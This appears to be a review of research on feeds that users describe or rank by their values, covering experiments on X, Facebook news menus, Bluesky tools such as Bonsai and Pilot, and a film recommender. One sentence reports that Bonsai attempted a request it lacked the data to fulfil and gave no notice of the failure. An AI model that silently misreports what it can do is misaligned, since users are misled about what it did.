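Jahanbakhsh and colleagues heard this from 13 people who talked through their choices. One participant cared about protecting nature but turned that slider down for X, because people there would "amplify the worst part of it". Others chose values to get the topics they wanted. Someone who wanted posts about AI turned up achievement and also got a motivational speaker, whom they liked. Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their answers to the values questionnaire. A platform that ranked posts by the questionnaire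 alone would therefore often get people's wishes wrong. The low correlation also weakens the audit's mismatch as evidence that users are unhappy with X's choices.

Labels can also mislead. Alexandria's definition of "Spam, Reposts, Bots", taken from the Reddit taxonomy, is "Commenting on the presence of unwanted or automated content". A user who turned this value down presumably wanted less spam. But a model following the definition literally would have looked for people complaining about spam, and the extension would then have hidden their complaints. The model also received the value's name, so it may have guessed what users meant, but the setting was still ambiguous.

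The model also misjudges some values. When Kolluri and colleagues checked 12 of them against human ratings, GPT-4o-mini was right about whether a value was present 81% of the time. Users of the full library chose about 38 values on average, so at that rate the model would misjudge around seven of them in each post. The test used an unusual mix of posts, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Random errors partly cancel out when a post's value scores are added together, unlike a consistent misreading of one value.

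Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that GPT-4o came closer to the average human rating than a typical individual did. But the person who moved the sliders may not read posts as the average person does. *Whose Values?* found that an ordinary language model agreed with individual readers even less than they agreed with one another. The personal adjustment used in the audit would help, but each user would have to rate some posts first.

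Value-ranked feeds could also become echo chambers. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed where everything matches a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality", but guessed, without data, that many people want to see a range of views. One of the 13 people who talked through their choices said it would be nice to see the other side without the feed presenting it in "such a monstrous way". Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can turn any value down, so that nobody could filter out an opposing value completely, though this would override some users' stated preferences.

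All these trials were short. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues saw each participant for one session, and Kolluri and colleagues gave people ten minutes, enough to rerank their feeds about seven times. Neither team ran a blind test of which feed people liked better, or followed them to see whether they kept their settings. Kolluri and colleagues propose a longer trial to test the platforms' argument that engagement shows what users really prefer. People would keep the tool, and researchers would see whether they drift back to X's own ranking.

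## Asking people to choose their own news

In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) ran a trial of a simpler decision, which news pages to follow on Facebook, and people could keep what they chose. The researchers asked users what mix of news they wanted, gave some of them an easy way to act on it, and checked about four weeks later whether the changes had lasted. Nobody typed a request, and the researchers didn't control Facebook's ranking, but they recorded both what people said they wanted and what they then did on their own accounts.

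### The news people have and the news they want

The researchers recruited people in the United States through Facebook ads that didn't reveal the study's subject. Between January and early March 2025, 3,353 people completed the first survey and let the researchers see which pages they followed. About a week later, 2,182 of them took a second survey, which contained the experiment, and 1,860 took a final one about four weeks after that. In the main analysis, 73% of participants were women, 62% had a college degree, 55% were Democrats, and 15% were Republicans. Reweighting the sample to match the US population gave similar results.

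Braghieri and colleagues described each outlet by its slant and reliability. Slant runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and reflects the politics of the Facebook users who share the outlet's articles. Reliability runs from 0 to 100 and comes from NewsGuard, a company whose analysts check nine things, such as whether an outlet repeatedly publishes false content and whether it corrects its errors. After explaining both measures and testing that participants understood them, the researchers showed them a grid with slant along one axis and reliability along the other. Each participant marked the point that matched their ideal mix of news pages.

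The pages people followed were, on average, more partisan and less reliable than the mix they marked. The average gap was 0.39 in partisanship, about the distance between MSNBC and The New York Times, and 15.1 points in reliability, about the distance between The Huffington Post and The New York Times.

Habit probably explains some of this. Only 28% of participants said they typically followed a news page because they had looked for it. The others usually followed one because they had seen somebody share a post or had accepted a suggestion from Facebook. When asked about the last news page they had followed, 70% couldn't remember it, and only 8% of those who said they could remember gave the right name.

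Mistaken beliefs are another likely cause. Participants judged the slant of their pages fairly well (the correlation between believed and measured slant was 0.61) but judged the pages' reliability poorly (0.19). Among people whose pages had an average reliability score below 60, 31% thought the average was above 80.

### Choosing with and without information

In the second survey, some participants saw a menu of 12 news pages they didn't follow, with a "follow" button next to each. Below that, they saw a list of up to 12 pages they already followed, with buttons to unfollow them. Each click changed the participant's real Facebook account. The researchers neither paid nor encouraged people to make changes.

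The researchers randomly assigned people to get the menu alone, the menu with the outlets' reliability scores, or the menu with the outlets' slant. Another group got the reliability scores without a menu, and a control group got nothing. The table shows how each group differed from the control group right after the survey. "One-sidedness" is the average slant of a person's pages, ignoring whether it leans left or right. It averaged 0.45 in the control group.

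| What people saw | One-sidedness | Reliability (points) | Distance from stated ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu only | −0.058 | +0.5 | −0.12σ |
| Menu and slant | −0.052 | +0.1 | −0.12σ |
| Menu and reliability scores | −0.073 | +2.5 | −0.12σ |
| Reliability scores only | −0.001 | −0.1 | 0.00σ |

Of the people who saw only the menu, 71% followed or unfollowed at least one page. By the end of the experiment they had added 1.9 pages on average, compared with 0.09 for people who got the scores without a menu. The menu gave them no new information, so these changes suggest that they had not already been following the pages they wanted.

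Choosing from the menu made people's news less one-sided but not clearly more reliable, although the vast majority had asked for high reliability. When the menu showed scores next to the outlets, reliability rose by 2.5 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. Information about slant made no clear difference to one-sidedness, presumably because people already knew roughly where the outlets stood. The information helped where people had been wrong. Someone can sincerely want reliable news and still ask for an unreliable outlet because they misjudge it.

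People who got the scores without a menu became more accurate about the reliability of well-known outlets, but they went on following the same pages. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) similarly found that a browser extension that put NewsGuard's labels in people's feeds and search results didn't measurably improve the quality of the news they read.

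The last column of the table is a little surprising, since all three menu groups moved equally close to their ideal. The reliability scores brought people closer to their ideal on reliability, but perhaps slightly less close on slant. The improvement was small partly because people added only about two pages to a list of nearly six. They also could have chosen better. With the same number of changes, the best possible choices would have brought the menu-only group almost twice as close to its ideal slant.

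The wording of a typed request to a feed could matter for the same reason. A user who asks for "more from this newspaper" may be wrong about the newspaper, and the feed will carry over that mistake. Asking for "more reliable news" instead leaves the software to judge reliability, which is an improvement only if the software judges better than the user does.

### How much the menu decided

Only 6.3% of the menu-only group added a news outlet from outside the menu in the next four weeks, so the researchers' choice of outlets for the menu matters a lot. They chose four conservative, four moderate and four liberal outlets. Half were highly reliable, half were middling, and none scored below 60 for reliability.

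The 12 outlets on the standard menu have an average slant of almost exactly zero, so even someone clicking at random would have ended up with a less one-sided list. A rough calculation from the group averages suggests that random clicks would have reduced one-sidedness by about 0.11, nearly twice as much as people's actual choices did. Braghieri and colleagues ran simulations and could reject the idea that people clicked at random, either among all the outlets or only among those on their own side. People seem to have favoured their own side somewhat, but not enough to cancel out the effect of the balanced menu.

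In an earlier experiment, reported in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020), randomly offering Facebook users subscriptions to conservative or liberal outlets also substantially changed the slant of the news sites they visited. The balanced menu may help explain why people's choices made their news more varied here, whereas ranking by stated preference on Twitter favoured their own side. People can also want a balanced set of newspapers and still dislike most individual posts from the other side.

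A person's average slant can be near the centre even if they follow no centrist outlets. Suppose somebody follows The New York Times (−0.55) and NPR (−0.61), for an average of −0.58. Adding Fox News (+0.80) brings the average to −0.12. Most of the change in the experiment was like this. Among people whose pages leaned one way, the share from the other side rose from about 2% to 8%, but the outlets people followed were no more moderate than before. Participants could mark only an average on the grid, so someone who marked the centre may have wanted neutral reporting and instead received a mix of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

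### From following to reading

Following a page makes its posts eligible for the feed, but Facebook's ranking still determines whether they appear. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, found that reactions to posts by 40 US news organisations fell by 78% over those years, although the organisations didn't post less. The researchers attribute the fall to Facebook ranking news lower. Meta reversed that policy in January 2025, the month the menu experiment began, so if people had followed the same pages a year earlier, they might have seen much less news as a result.

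Participants did report seeing more posts from the pages they had added. To find out whether they also read more outside Facebook, Braghieri and colleagues used a browser extension that logged visits to news sites for the participants who had installed it. They compared people who had randomly received a menu with people who hadn't. Comparing followers with non-followers would have been misleading, because people follow outlets they already like.

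Getting a menu made people 19.5 percentage points more likely to follow a given page on it, and about 2 points more likely to visit that outlet's website in the next month. If the menu increased visits only by getting people to follow pages, the effect of following a page is:

2 / 0.195 ≈ 10 percentage points

The researchers' more exact estimate is an increase of 10.5 points over the control group's visit rate of 9%, which more than doubles the chance of a visit, but the margin of error runs from about 1 point to 20. The menu may also have reminded some people of an outlet they then visited without following, which would make the estimate too high. On the other hand, the extension missed everything people read on their phones.

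The changes lasted. When participants saw the same menu again in the final survey, they had unfollowed only 5% of the pages they had added. People who had used a menu trusted the news on Facebook slightly more than the control group did (by about 0.13 standard deviations). They were also slightly more satisfied with it (by 0.11 standard deviations), though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

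### Curating a feed for somebody else

Choosing outlets is very different from choosing and ordering the posts in a feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 select and arrange posts by hand during hour-long interviews in October and December 2024.

Kim and colleagues wanted participants whose behaviour differed from their stated preferences, and used a short survey to find them. People had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they wanted to see similar ones. Anyone who engaged with a low-quality type of post but gave that type one coin or none counted as having a gap between behaviour and preference. Of 38 eligible people, 34 had such a gap, and the researchers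 excluded the other four. The test was easy to meet because an even split would give each post only 1.25 coins, so giving a post one coin doesn't clearly indicate rejection. The study therefore can't show how common such gaps are.

In the interview, each participant picked one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They described the values that should guide that user's feed, then arranged 15 real Facebook posts into a feed, throwing out any they didn't want. Afterwards the interviewer showed them the same posts ranked by how much engagement each had received on Facebook.

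To compare the two feeds, the researchers used rank-biased overlap (RBO), a measure of similarity between ordered lists that gives the most weight to the top. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, set out the calculation. For each depth d, count the posts that are in the top d of both lists and divide by d. This gives the agreement at that depth, A. The score is a weighted average of the agreements:

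RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p A₂ + p² A₃ + …)

The value of p is between 0 and 1, and a lower p puts more of the weight on the first few posts. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Suppose the engagement feed shows posts A, B, C and D in that order, p is 0.5, and the lists agree completely after the fourth post.

| Curated order | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
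| A, B, D, C | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.96 |
| B, A, C, D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Swapping the top two posts cuts the score in half, while swapping the bottom two hardly changes it. This suits feeds because many people never scroll to the end.

Kim and colleagues also generated random feeds from the same 15 posts. Participants' feeds were 0.67 standard deviations less similar to the engagement feed than the random feeds were. If participants had ignored whatever made posts popular, their feeds should have been about as similar to it as the random ones, so the lower similarity means they tended to move popular posts down or remove them. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top and were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed.

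The comparison favored the participants' choices, though. The researchers had picked the posts to contrast good sources with bad ones, and the engagement feed had untrustworthy sources near the top, so rejecting bad sources also meant rejecting popular posts. The feed also used total engagement from all Facebook users, whereas a real engagement-trained feed would predict what a particular user will click on.

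Four participants made feeds that resembled the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. Two people are very little evidence, but their difficulty matches what happened on Facebook when people chose from the menu without scores.

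Experts don't always agree on which sources are good, either. The Daily Caller, a conservative site, had a perfect NewsGuard score of 100 in the Facebook experiment and was a reserve choice for the menu's "higher reliability" outlets. Kim and colleagues list it as a hyper-partisan source, which they count as low quality. Some choices that look like users' mistakes may be disagreements with the raters.

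### Choices that make the chooser look good

People overreport how much news they follow because following the news is socially desirable, according to *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*. They may exaggerate their wish for reliable and balanced news for the same reason.

Kim and colleagues used imaginary users to reduce this pressure, since participants didn't have to defend their own tastes. But choosing for somebody else can also make people more high-minded. A person may choose balanced, fact-checked articles for an undecided 18-year-old but watch celebrity gossip themselves. The interview script suggested values to discuss, including diversity, trustworthiness and educational value, but it didn't mention entertainment, and only five of the 20 participants brought it up. Participants generally found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement feed, but they had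 just spent much of an hour making them.

Braghieri and colleagues tested whether people were trying to please the researchers. They gave another 310 people the menu with reliability scores, but first gave up access to these people's Facebook data and told them so. They asked for access again in the final survey, and 99% of those who took the survey agreed. Reliability had risen by 1.8 points in this group, compared with 2.3 points at the same stage among people who knew the researchers could see their choices. The difference could easily be chance, so most of the effect doesn't depend on being watched.

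This test covers what people clicked, but not the ideal they had marked on the grid, which the researchers always saw. Some people may also have followed a serious newspaper because they liked the idea of reading it. By the estimate above, only about one in ten new follows led to a recorded visit to the outlet's website within a month. Many of the other followers may have read the outlet's posts on Facebook or its articles on a phone, but some probably read nothing from it.

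## Feeds that Bluesky users describe for themselves

The value-ranking tools for X could only reorder posts that X had already selected. Bluesky, a text-based social network similar to Twitter, also lets outsiders choose which posts to consider for a feed, so a user's own description can guide that choice. Three research teams have used this openness to study what happens when people describe the feed they want.

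### Why outsiders can build feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky introduced custom feeds in 2023. Anyone can write one, run it on their own server and publish it for other people to add to their app. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to that server, which sends back a ranked list of posts, as *Paper Skygest* (2026), a paper about a feed of academic research, explains. Other open networks, such as Mastodon, also give outside developers this kind of access. X, YouTube and Meta's apps don't, so a tool that builds whole feeds can't run on them, according to Schwarz (2026), in *What happens when social media users take back control?*

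Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* that Bluesky now has over 45 million users and more than 100,000 custom feeds. The 24 feed makers they interviewed were unpaid hobbyists who got little feedback from their readers. Most custom feeds simply collect posts containing certain keywords. Feed makers also lack Bluesky's detailed records of user behaviour, which makes it hard to build a good engagement-trained feed.

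In March 2026 Bluesky unveiled Attie, an invitation-only app that builds feeds from plain-language descriptions. People could already make feeds without coding by using free tools such as SkyFeed, which hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024, although The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) reported that coding knowledge had been required. These tools let people assemble feeds from ready-made rules, but users still had to translate what they wanted into keywords and filters.

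### One request through Bonsai

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a typed description into a working Bluesky feed in four steps: planning, sourcing, curating and ranking. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4o, the language model they used, include the example request "I want posts about cute dogs and cats".

In the planning step, the model turns the request into a few single-word search terms, such as "dogs", "pets" and "adorable". Bonsai looks these up in a database of about 1,800 existing feeds, lists and sets of accounts, then drafts a plan for the user to edit. In the paper's example, the plan for a pet feed has four sources: a custom feed called "Tuxedo Cats", the accounts the user follows, and searches for "cat" and "dog". It also lists what to include (adorable photos and videos, pet-care tips) and what to limit (distressing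 animal content, posts that aren't about pets). The user marks each item to include as "strongly prefer" or "prefer", and each item to limit as "show less often" or "never show".

In the next stage, sourcing, Bonsai collects up to 100 posts from each source from the past 96 hours, so the pet feed starts with at most 400 posts. It then checks for new posts every 30 minutes. If the sources have no good dog posts, the user can add another source.

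To curate a feed, GPT-4o reads each post, including any images, and scores it from 0 to 10. A post that matches a strong preference gets 8 to 10, and one that matches an ordinary preference gets 5 to 7. Posts the user asked to see less often get 1 or 2. Posts the user asked never to see get 0, and Bonsai removes them however popular they are. Posts the user said nothing about get 3 or 4. The researchers told the model to include these liberally for variety, so a user who asks only for dogs and cats will see some other things too.

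The final step, ranking, combines relevance with how recent and how popular each post is. Bonsai calculates popularity from the reactions of all Bluesky users:

popularity = likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies

It then ranks the posts on each of the three measures and takes a weighted average of each post's ranks. The post with the lowest average goes at the top of the feed. The user picks the weights by choosing a preset. "Balanced" weights all three measures equally, while "Focused" gives most of the weight to relevance (80% in this example, with 10% for each of the other two). Suppose there are only three posts, and the user has asked to see fewer posts that aren't about pets.

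| Post | Relevance | Age | Popularity | Average rank, Balanced | Average rank, Focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy photo | 10 (1st) | 2 hours (2nd) | 12 (3rd) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Cat-care tips | 7 (2nd) | 30 hours (3rd) | 120 (2nd) | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Joke about airports | 2 (3rd) | 1 hour (1st) | 330 (1st) | 1.7 | 2.6 |

With the Balanced preset, the airport joke comes first, although the user asked for fewer posts like it. Other people's engagement can still outweigh the request, even though Bonsai doesn't predict what this user will click on. Unlike on an ordinary platform, the user can see the setting responsible and change it.

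### Eleven days with a home-made feed

In the summer of 2025, El Malki and colleagues gave Bonsai to 15 Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, and interviewed them before and after. The participants used it for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds in total. The study was exploratory and had no control group, so it can show what people did with such a tool and what they thought of it, but not how much better off they were.

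The researchers also checked whether the feeds followed the requests. Seven people compared posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds with the users' written preferences. They judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant, and said that 7% should have been excluded. The feeds followed the requests fairly well, but at that rate a feed of 20 posts would still include one or two that the user had asked not to see.

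Participants mostly used Bonsai to find new material and to filter out what they disliked. Fifteen of the 36 feeds included a request to remove or reduce something, such as "outrage-farming content". One participant followed researchers who also posted about politics, and was pleased to see their research posts without the political ones. The same person had muted 30 words on Bluesky, but political posts still got through.

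Some users also enjoyed liking or replying to posts without worrying about how that would affect their feed. On an engagement-trained feed, a like both sends a message to another person and influences what the ranking system shows next. Bonsai separates these two functions, at least for the user's own likes.

Four people worked on their feeds and thought the improvement was worth the effort. Five made few changes and were satisfied with a good-enough feed. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up on it or built a different one that worked better. One of them had asked for posts by people nearby. Bonsai has no data on where people are, but it attempted the request anyway and gave no notice that it couldn't fulfill it.

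Others struggled to put their preferences into words, or were reluctant to. One participant found it hard to describe their sense of humour. Another wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it. A third, talking about choosing which news to see, said "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". A feed trained on engagement could adapt to these preferences without users having to write them down.

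Several participants therefore wanted a hybrid: they would set the direction in words, and the software would learn the rest from examples or from their behaviour. One wanted more control but said "I also want to continue to be lazy". This hybrid is close to the mixture Meta says it uses, but Bonsai's users could see the plan and the weights, and would presumably want to keep seeing them.

### Questions that fill the gaps in a first description

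Bonsai depends heavily on what the user types first. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people's first descriptions leave out much of what matters to them. Somebody who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered whether sarcasm or political jokes count, or said what would spoil the feed. The paper calls this the "articulation gap" and connects it to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to plan for the ideal case and overlook what could go wrong.

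Their remedy is a chatbot, running on GPT-5, that interviews the user. It asks one question at a time, first about the purpose of the feed, then about topics, and finally about the qualities a post should have. After each answer, the user says whether the preference is mild, ordinary or essential. One participant had asked for news about their community, so the chatbot asked which area they meant, and they answered northeast Ohio. Another had asked for live updates, scores and trade rumours from "different sports". Their first description had produced a feed mostly about soccer, and they named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts only when the chatbot asked.

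The chatbot then writes a detailed guide to which kinds of post deserve a high, middling or zero score. GPT-5 first removes posts on irrelevant topics and then uses the guide to score the rest. The steps are separate because, with a single score, posts on a forbidden topic could still do well by meeting the user's other wishes.

To test the interview, Popowski and colleagues recruited 400 regular Twitter/X users in the United States. Everyone first described a feed in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to the interview or a structured form, which asked for a second written description and listed things to consider, such as the feed's purpose, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. The comparison tested whether reminding people what to think about would work as well as interviewing them.

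For each person, the software built one feed from the first description and one from the second. Both feeds drew from the same pool of 10,000 to 20,000 Bluesky posts. Participants saw the top 20 posts of each feed side by side, without being told which was which. They rated every post and said which feed they preferred.

| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
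|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Structured form | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People rated their overall preference on a seven-point scale. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for both the direction and the strength of each preference. The interview group's preference for the second feed was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), while the form group showed no reliable preference (p = 0.53). These separate results don't prove that the groups differ, so the researchers also compared them directly. The interview group favoured their second feed more strongly than the form group did (p = 0.028), a difference the researchers call modest.

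Interviewed participants also rated individual posts higher in the interview feed than in their first feed. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in the first, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. In a statistical model, the odds of a higher rating were 1.28 times as high for the interview feed as for the first feed. The form made no reliable difference to ratings.

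It's less clear why the interview worked. The chatbot gave the ranking model a long scoring guide, while the first feed relied on a few sentences from the user. Some of the improvement may have come from the guide's detail and not from anything the user added in the interview. The experiment didn't test having the chatbot expand the first description without asking questions, which would have separated these two effects.

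The interview also seems to have changed people's standards, so they may have judged their first feed by standards they didn't have when they described it. Interviewed participants rated posts in their *first* feed lower than the form group did, although both groups had written their first descriptions in the same way. Thinking harder about what they wanted may have made them fussier, which would mean the interview brought their stated preferences closer to their reflective ones. But participants often repeated the chatbot's suggestions, sometimes copying and pasting them, so some of the new standards may have come from the chatbot.

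An earlier version of the interview did less well. In a study of 102 people, 40% of those interviewed preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred the first one, even though they approved of 67% of the posts in the interview feeds and 60% in the first feeds. A feed can apparently contain better posts without being better overall. The researchers revised the chatbot's instructions to make the descriptions less narrow, but some participants in the larger study still found their interview feeds "extremely repetitive". The software scores each post separately, so it can't account for similarity between posts.

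Too much detail could also crowd out the main request. One participant asked for posts about *Star Wars* but got fewer of them after the interview, because the stock of posts included few on that topic and the added preferences diluted the original request. A larger stock would probably help, and the chatbot could also check what is available before asking for so much detail.

### Requests that keywords could not carry

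In Bonsai and the interview study, a language model scores the posts, and it can be hard to tell why a post got a 7. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *Pilot*, wanted people to be able to see what their requests had done and correct them. Pilot's language model turns a typed request into suggested rules, such as lowering posts about a topic, and the user accepts or rejects each one. The model never scores or reorders posts. A fixed formula does that:

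priority = total weight of matching rules − g × ln(2 + age in hours)

The setting g controls how fast posts sink as they age. On the "Balanced" setting, g is 1.8, which puts a day-old post about 3.4 points behind a two-hour-old one. The highest weight the model can suggest for a rule is +3, so a user who accepts it will still see the newer post first. On the "Timeless" setting, g is 0.5 and the gap is less than one point, so a weight of +1 is enough to put the older post first. Few users would guess this from the numbers on the screen, and at least one participant picked a weight at random.

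Goyal and colleagues watched seven people build feeds with a simple version, in which rules could refer only to keywords and authors. One wanted less politics but couldn't find keywords that captured it, so they lowered the priority of particular authors instead. Ten people, including two from the first study, then tried three fuller versions, which the researchers call control surfaces. Each included nearly everything in the one before.

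| Control surface | What users could do | What they still could not say |
|---|---|---|
| A | Press buttons on a post to see more or less like it | Why they liked or disliked the post |
| B | Also write keyword and author filters, type requests, and edit a list of their rules | What kind of post they meant, if its text didn't use the right words |
| C | Also match topics by meaning, pick a topic shown on a post, set weights, read explanations and undo changes | How varied or balanced the whole feed should be |

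With surface A, one person pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Surface B let people explain what they wanted, but seven of the ten had trouble because it matched words literally. One person looking for opinion pieces pointed out that an op-ed seldom contains the word "op-ed". Another asked for academic papers, got a rule for the keyword "academic", and complained that the system "just rephrased what I wrote". The language model could read the request well enough, but surface B's keyword rules gave it almost no way to express a *kind* of post, which limited the benefit of letting people type whatever they liked.

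Surface C partly solved this. A language model had labelled each post with up to five topics, and a rule could match labels with a similar meaning. One participant had emptied their feed by excluding a dietary word, because the filter also removed useful posts that mentioned it. When they switched the rule to match by meaning, the posts came back. Pilot requires a closer match to hide a post than to promote one, because users may never learn that a post was wrongly hidden, whereas they can see one that was wrongly promoted. The language model influences the ranking indirectly through its labels, even though it doesn't score anything.

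Even with surface C, people couldn't ask for everything they wanted. Some wanted to filter posts by whether the source was trustworthy. Six wanted more variety, more balance or an occasional surprise, and one liked the idea of "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me". Like the interview system, Pilot evaluates each post separately, so it can't carry out requests about the overall mix of posts.

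Four people found a surface with fewer controls more demanding than one with more, often because they couldn't tell whether a change had done what they meant. But the number who agreed that the controls got in the way of reading rose from one with surface A to three with B and five with C. With surface C, nine of the ten people still used the simple buttons, and only four typed a request. Some saved plain-language requests for big changes, while others used them because they couldn't think of the right keyword.

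There was no clear favourite either. All ten participants tried surface A first. Of the five who then tried B before C, three preferred B, while four of the five who tried C before B preferred C. With so few people and one session of about 75 minutes each, these preferences may reflect the order as much as the surfaces. The study also couldn't show whether people would neglect the controls over time, though one participant said they would go to Reddit if using social media started to feel like work.

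### What the described feeds had to beat

None of these studies compared a described feed with a mature engagement-trained feed under controlled conditions. In the interview experiment, the comparison feed was built from the user's own first description. GPT-5 ranked the same posts for both feeds, without any record of what the person had clicked on. The 48% to 29% result is good evidence that a more complete description makes a better feed, but it doesn't show that either feed would have beaten X's. Everyone in the experiment used X regularly and could have made that comparison.

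Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds. The Twitter users studied by Milli and colleagues wanted to see more tweets like 65% of those the platform's algorithm chose, but the two figures aren't really comparable, because the questions differed and Twitter's algorithm could draw on accounts people had chosen to follow. The interview feeds also had far fewer posts to choose from than a real platform would, and a few participants got no posts at all. A feed built from a user's description might do considerably better with millions of posts available.

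The study compared Pilot only with other versions of Pilot. All three versions used the same ranking formula, and the researchers studied what people could express and correct but did not measure how good the resulting feeds were.

Bonsai's participants compared it with engagement-trained feeds only informally and from memory, and the closest comparison was with Bluesky's own feed. El Malki and colleagues acknowledge that Bluesky has less content and weaker engagement-based feeds than Twitter or Instagram. One participant called their Bonsai feed "way better than the Discover feed", Bluesky's main set of recommendations. The same participant said they could already "get a really good feed" on Twitter by pressing "not interested" and being careful about what they clicked.

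## Teaching a recommender to follow typed requests

The Bluesky tools could have a language model read every candidate post because there were relatively few. X has far more posts. Social Media Today quoted Elon Musk saying that Grok would read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day. Reading each post once may be feasible, but checking each one against every user's request is much more work. If a million users typed different requests, comparing them all with one day's posts would take more than 100 trillion judgements, and users would expect results within seconds.

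Carroll and colleagues point out that putting many posts into one prompt doesn't solve this, because the prompt soon becomes too long or too slow to process. In CTRL-Rec, they use a large language model only to produce training examples, which they use to train models that need less computation to give roughly the same answers. They built and tested the system on films because they could find no large, current public collection of social media posts with engagement records.

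### Copying a large model's judgements

The researchers started with MovieLens, a public dataset of about 32 million ratings of 87,000 films. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write requests that people with the tastes reflected in those ratings might make. Some were for one evening ("need something short"), some were standing rules, and some combined conditions, such as "Horror from 1990s BUT NOT zombies".

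Another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, then rated how well randomly chosen films matched each request, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers used the probability the model gave to each possible rating, and calculated the average:

expected rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

If the model predicts a 10% chance that a film is rated 2, 20% for 3, 40% for 4 and 30% for 5, the film's score is the weighted average, 3.9. This preserves small differences between films that would otherwise all get a 4.

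With 220,000 of these examples, Carroll and colleagues trained a pair of *embedding models*, which turn text into lists of numbers. One model, f, produces a list for the user and their request, and the other, g, produces a list for each film. Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results gives an estimate of the large model's judgement:

match(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

Here u is the user, i is the film and r is the request. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, one for humour and one for cruelty. A request for "funny but not mean" might become (1.0, −0.8). A gentle comedy at (0.7, 0.1) would score 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62, and a cruel one at (0.9, 0.8) would score 0.90 − 0.64 = 0.26. Real lists are much longer, and their numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

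The system can calculate the films' lists in advance, so a new request takes one run of an embedding model and some fast arithmetic. For 10 million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, Carroll and colleagues estimate that this is at least 100 million times as efficient as running the large model on every pair of item and request. This efficiency also lets the system search the whole catalogue, so a request can influence candidate sourcing as well as reranking.

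The match then joins the recommender's other signals in the blended score. Because blending ranks had worked better than blending raw scores, the experiments combined each film's place in two lists:

combined rank = w × rank by match + (1 − w) × rank by predicted engagement

The researchers set w to 0.995. Suppose film A ranks 40th by match and 30,000th by engagement, and film B ranks 150th by match and 2,000th by engagement.

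- Film A: 0.995 × 40 + 0.005 × 30,000 = 189.8
- Film B: 0.995 × 150 + 0.005 × 2,000 = 159.3

Film B comes first because its number is lower. Engagement has a weight of only 0.5%, but it can still decide between two good matches because ranks in such a large catalogue can be tens of thousands of places apart. This calculation follows the paper's description of the step as interpolation. However, the paper's formula for raw scores has no (1 − w), and taken literally, it would make the request and engagement count about equally.

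### What the shortcut can miss

Some of the example results show that the matching is approximate. For "Movies with a green ogre", CTRL-Rec's top five were *Shrek 2*, *Shrek*, *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*, although there are two more *Shrek* films.

There is also a mathematical limit on what embeddings can do. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how long the lists must be for some request to exist that returns any chosen set of k documents out of n, with a clear gap in score between the chosen documents and the rest. Each set needs its own request, and the lists for these requests must be some distance apart. Only so many fit in a space with d dimensions, so:

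d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, and γ is half the required gap. With γ at 0.1, being able to return any set of 100 documents out of a million requires lists of at least 425 numbers, and any set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296. Most embeddings in web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 numbers.

Few people want an arbitrary set of posts. Someone who asks for "more comedies", for example, wants films that already resemble one another. The limit matters more for requests that combine unrelated things, such as posts about cranes or tax law but nothing sad. A platform could use embeddings to find a few hundred candidates and then have a language model check those closely.

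### Simulated users and nineteen real ones

Carroll and colleagues tested how far requests could move recommendations by pairing MovieLens users at random and trying to make one person's top ten resemble the other's. They compared genre and decade filters alone with the same filters plus typed requests. Gemini stood in for the user, writing a request based on the target list and trying again based on the result, up to three times. Filters alone closed much of the gap between the lists. Adding requests closed up to about 45% of the remaining gap when the lists started far apart, and about 30% when they started close together.

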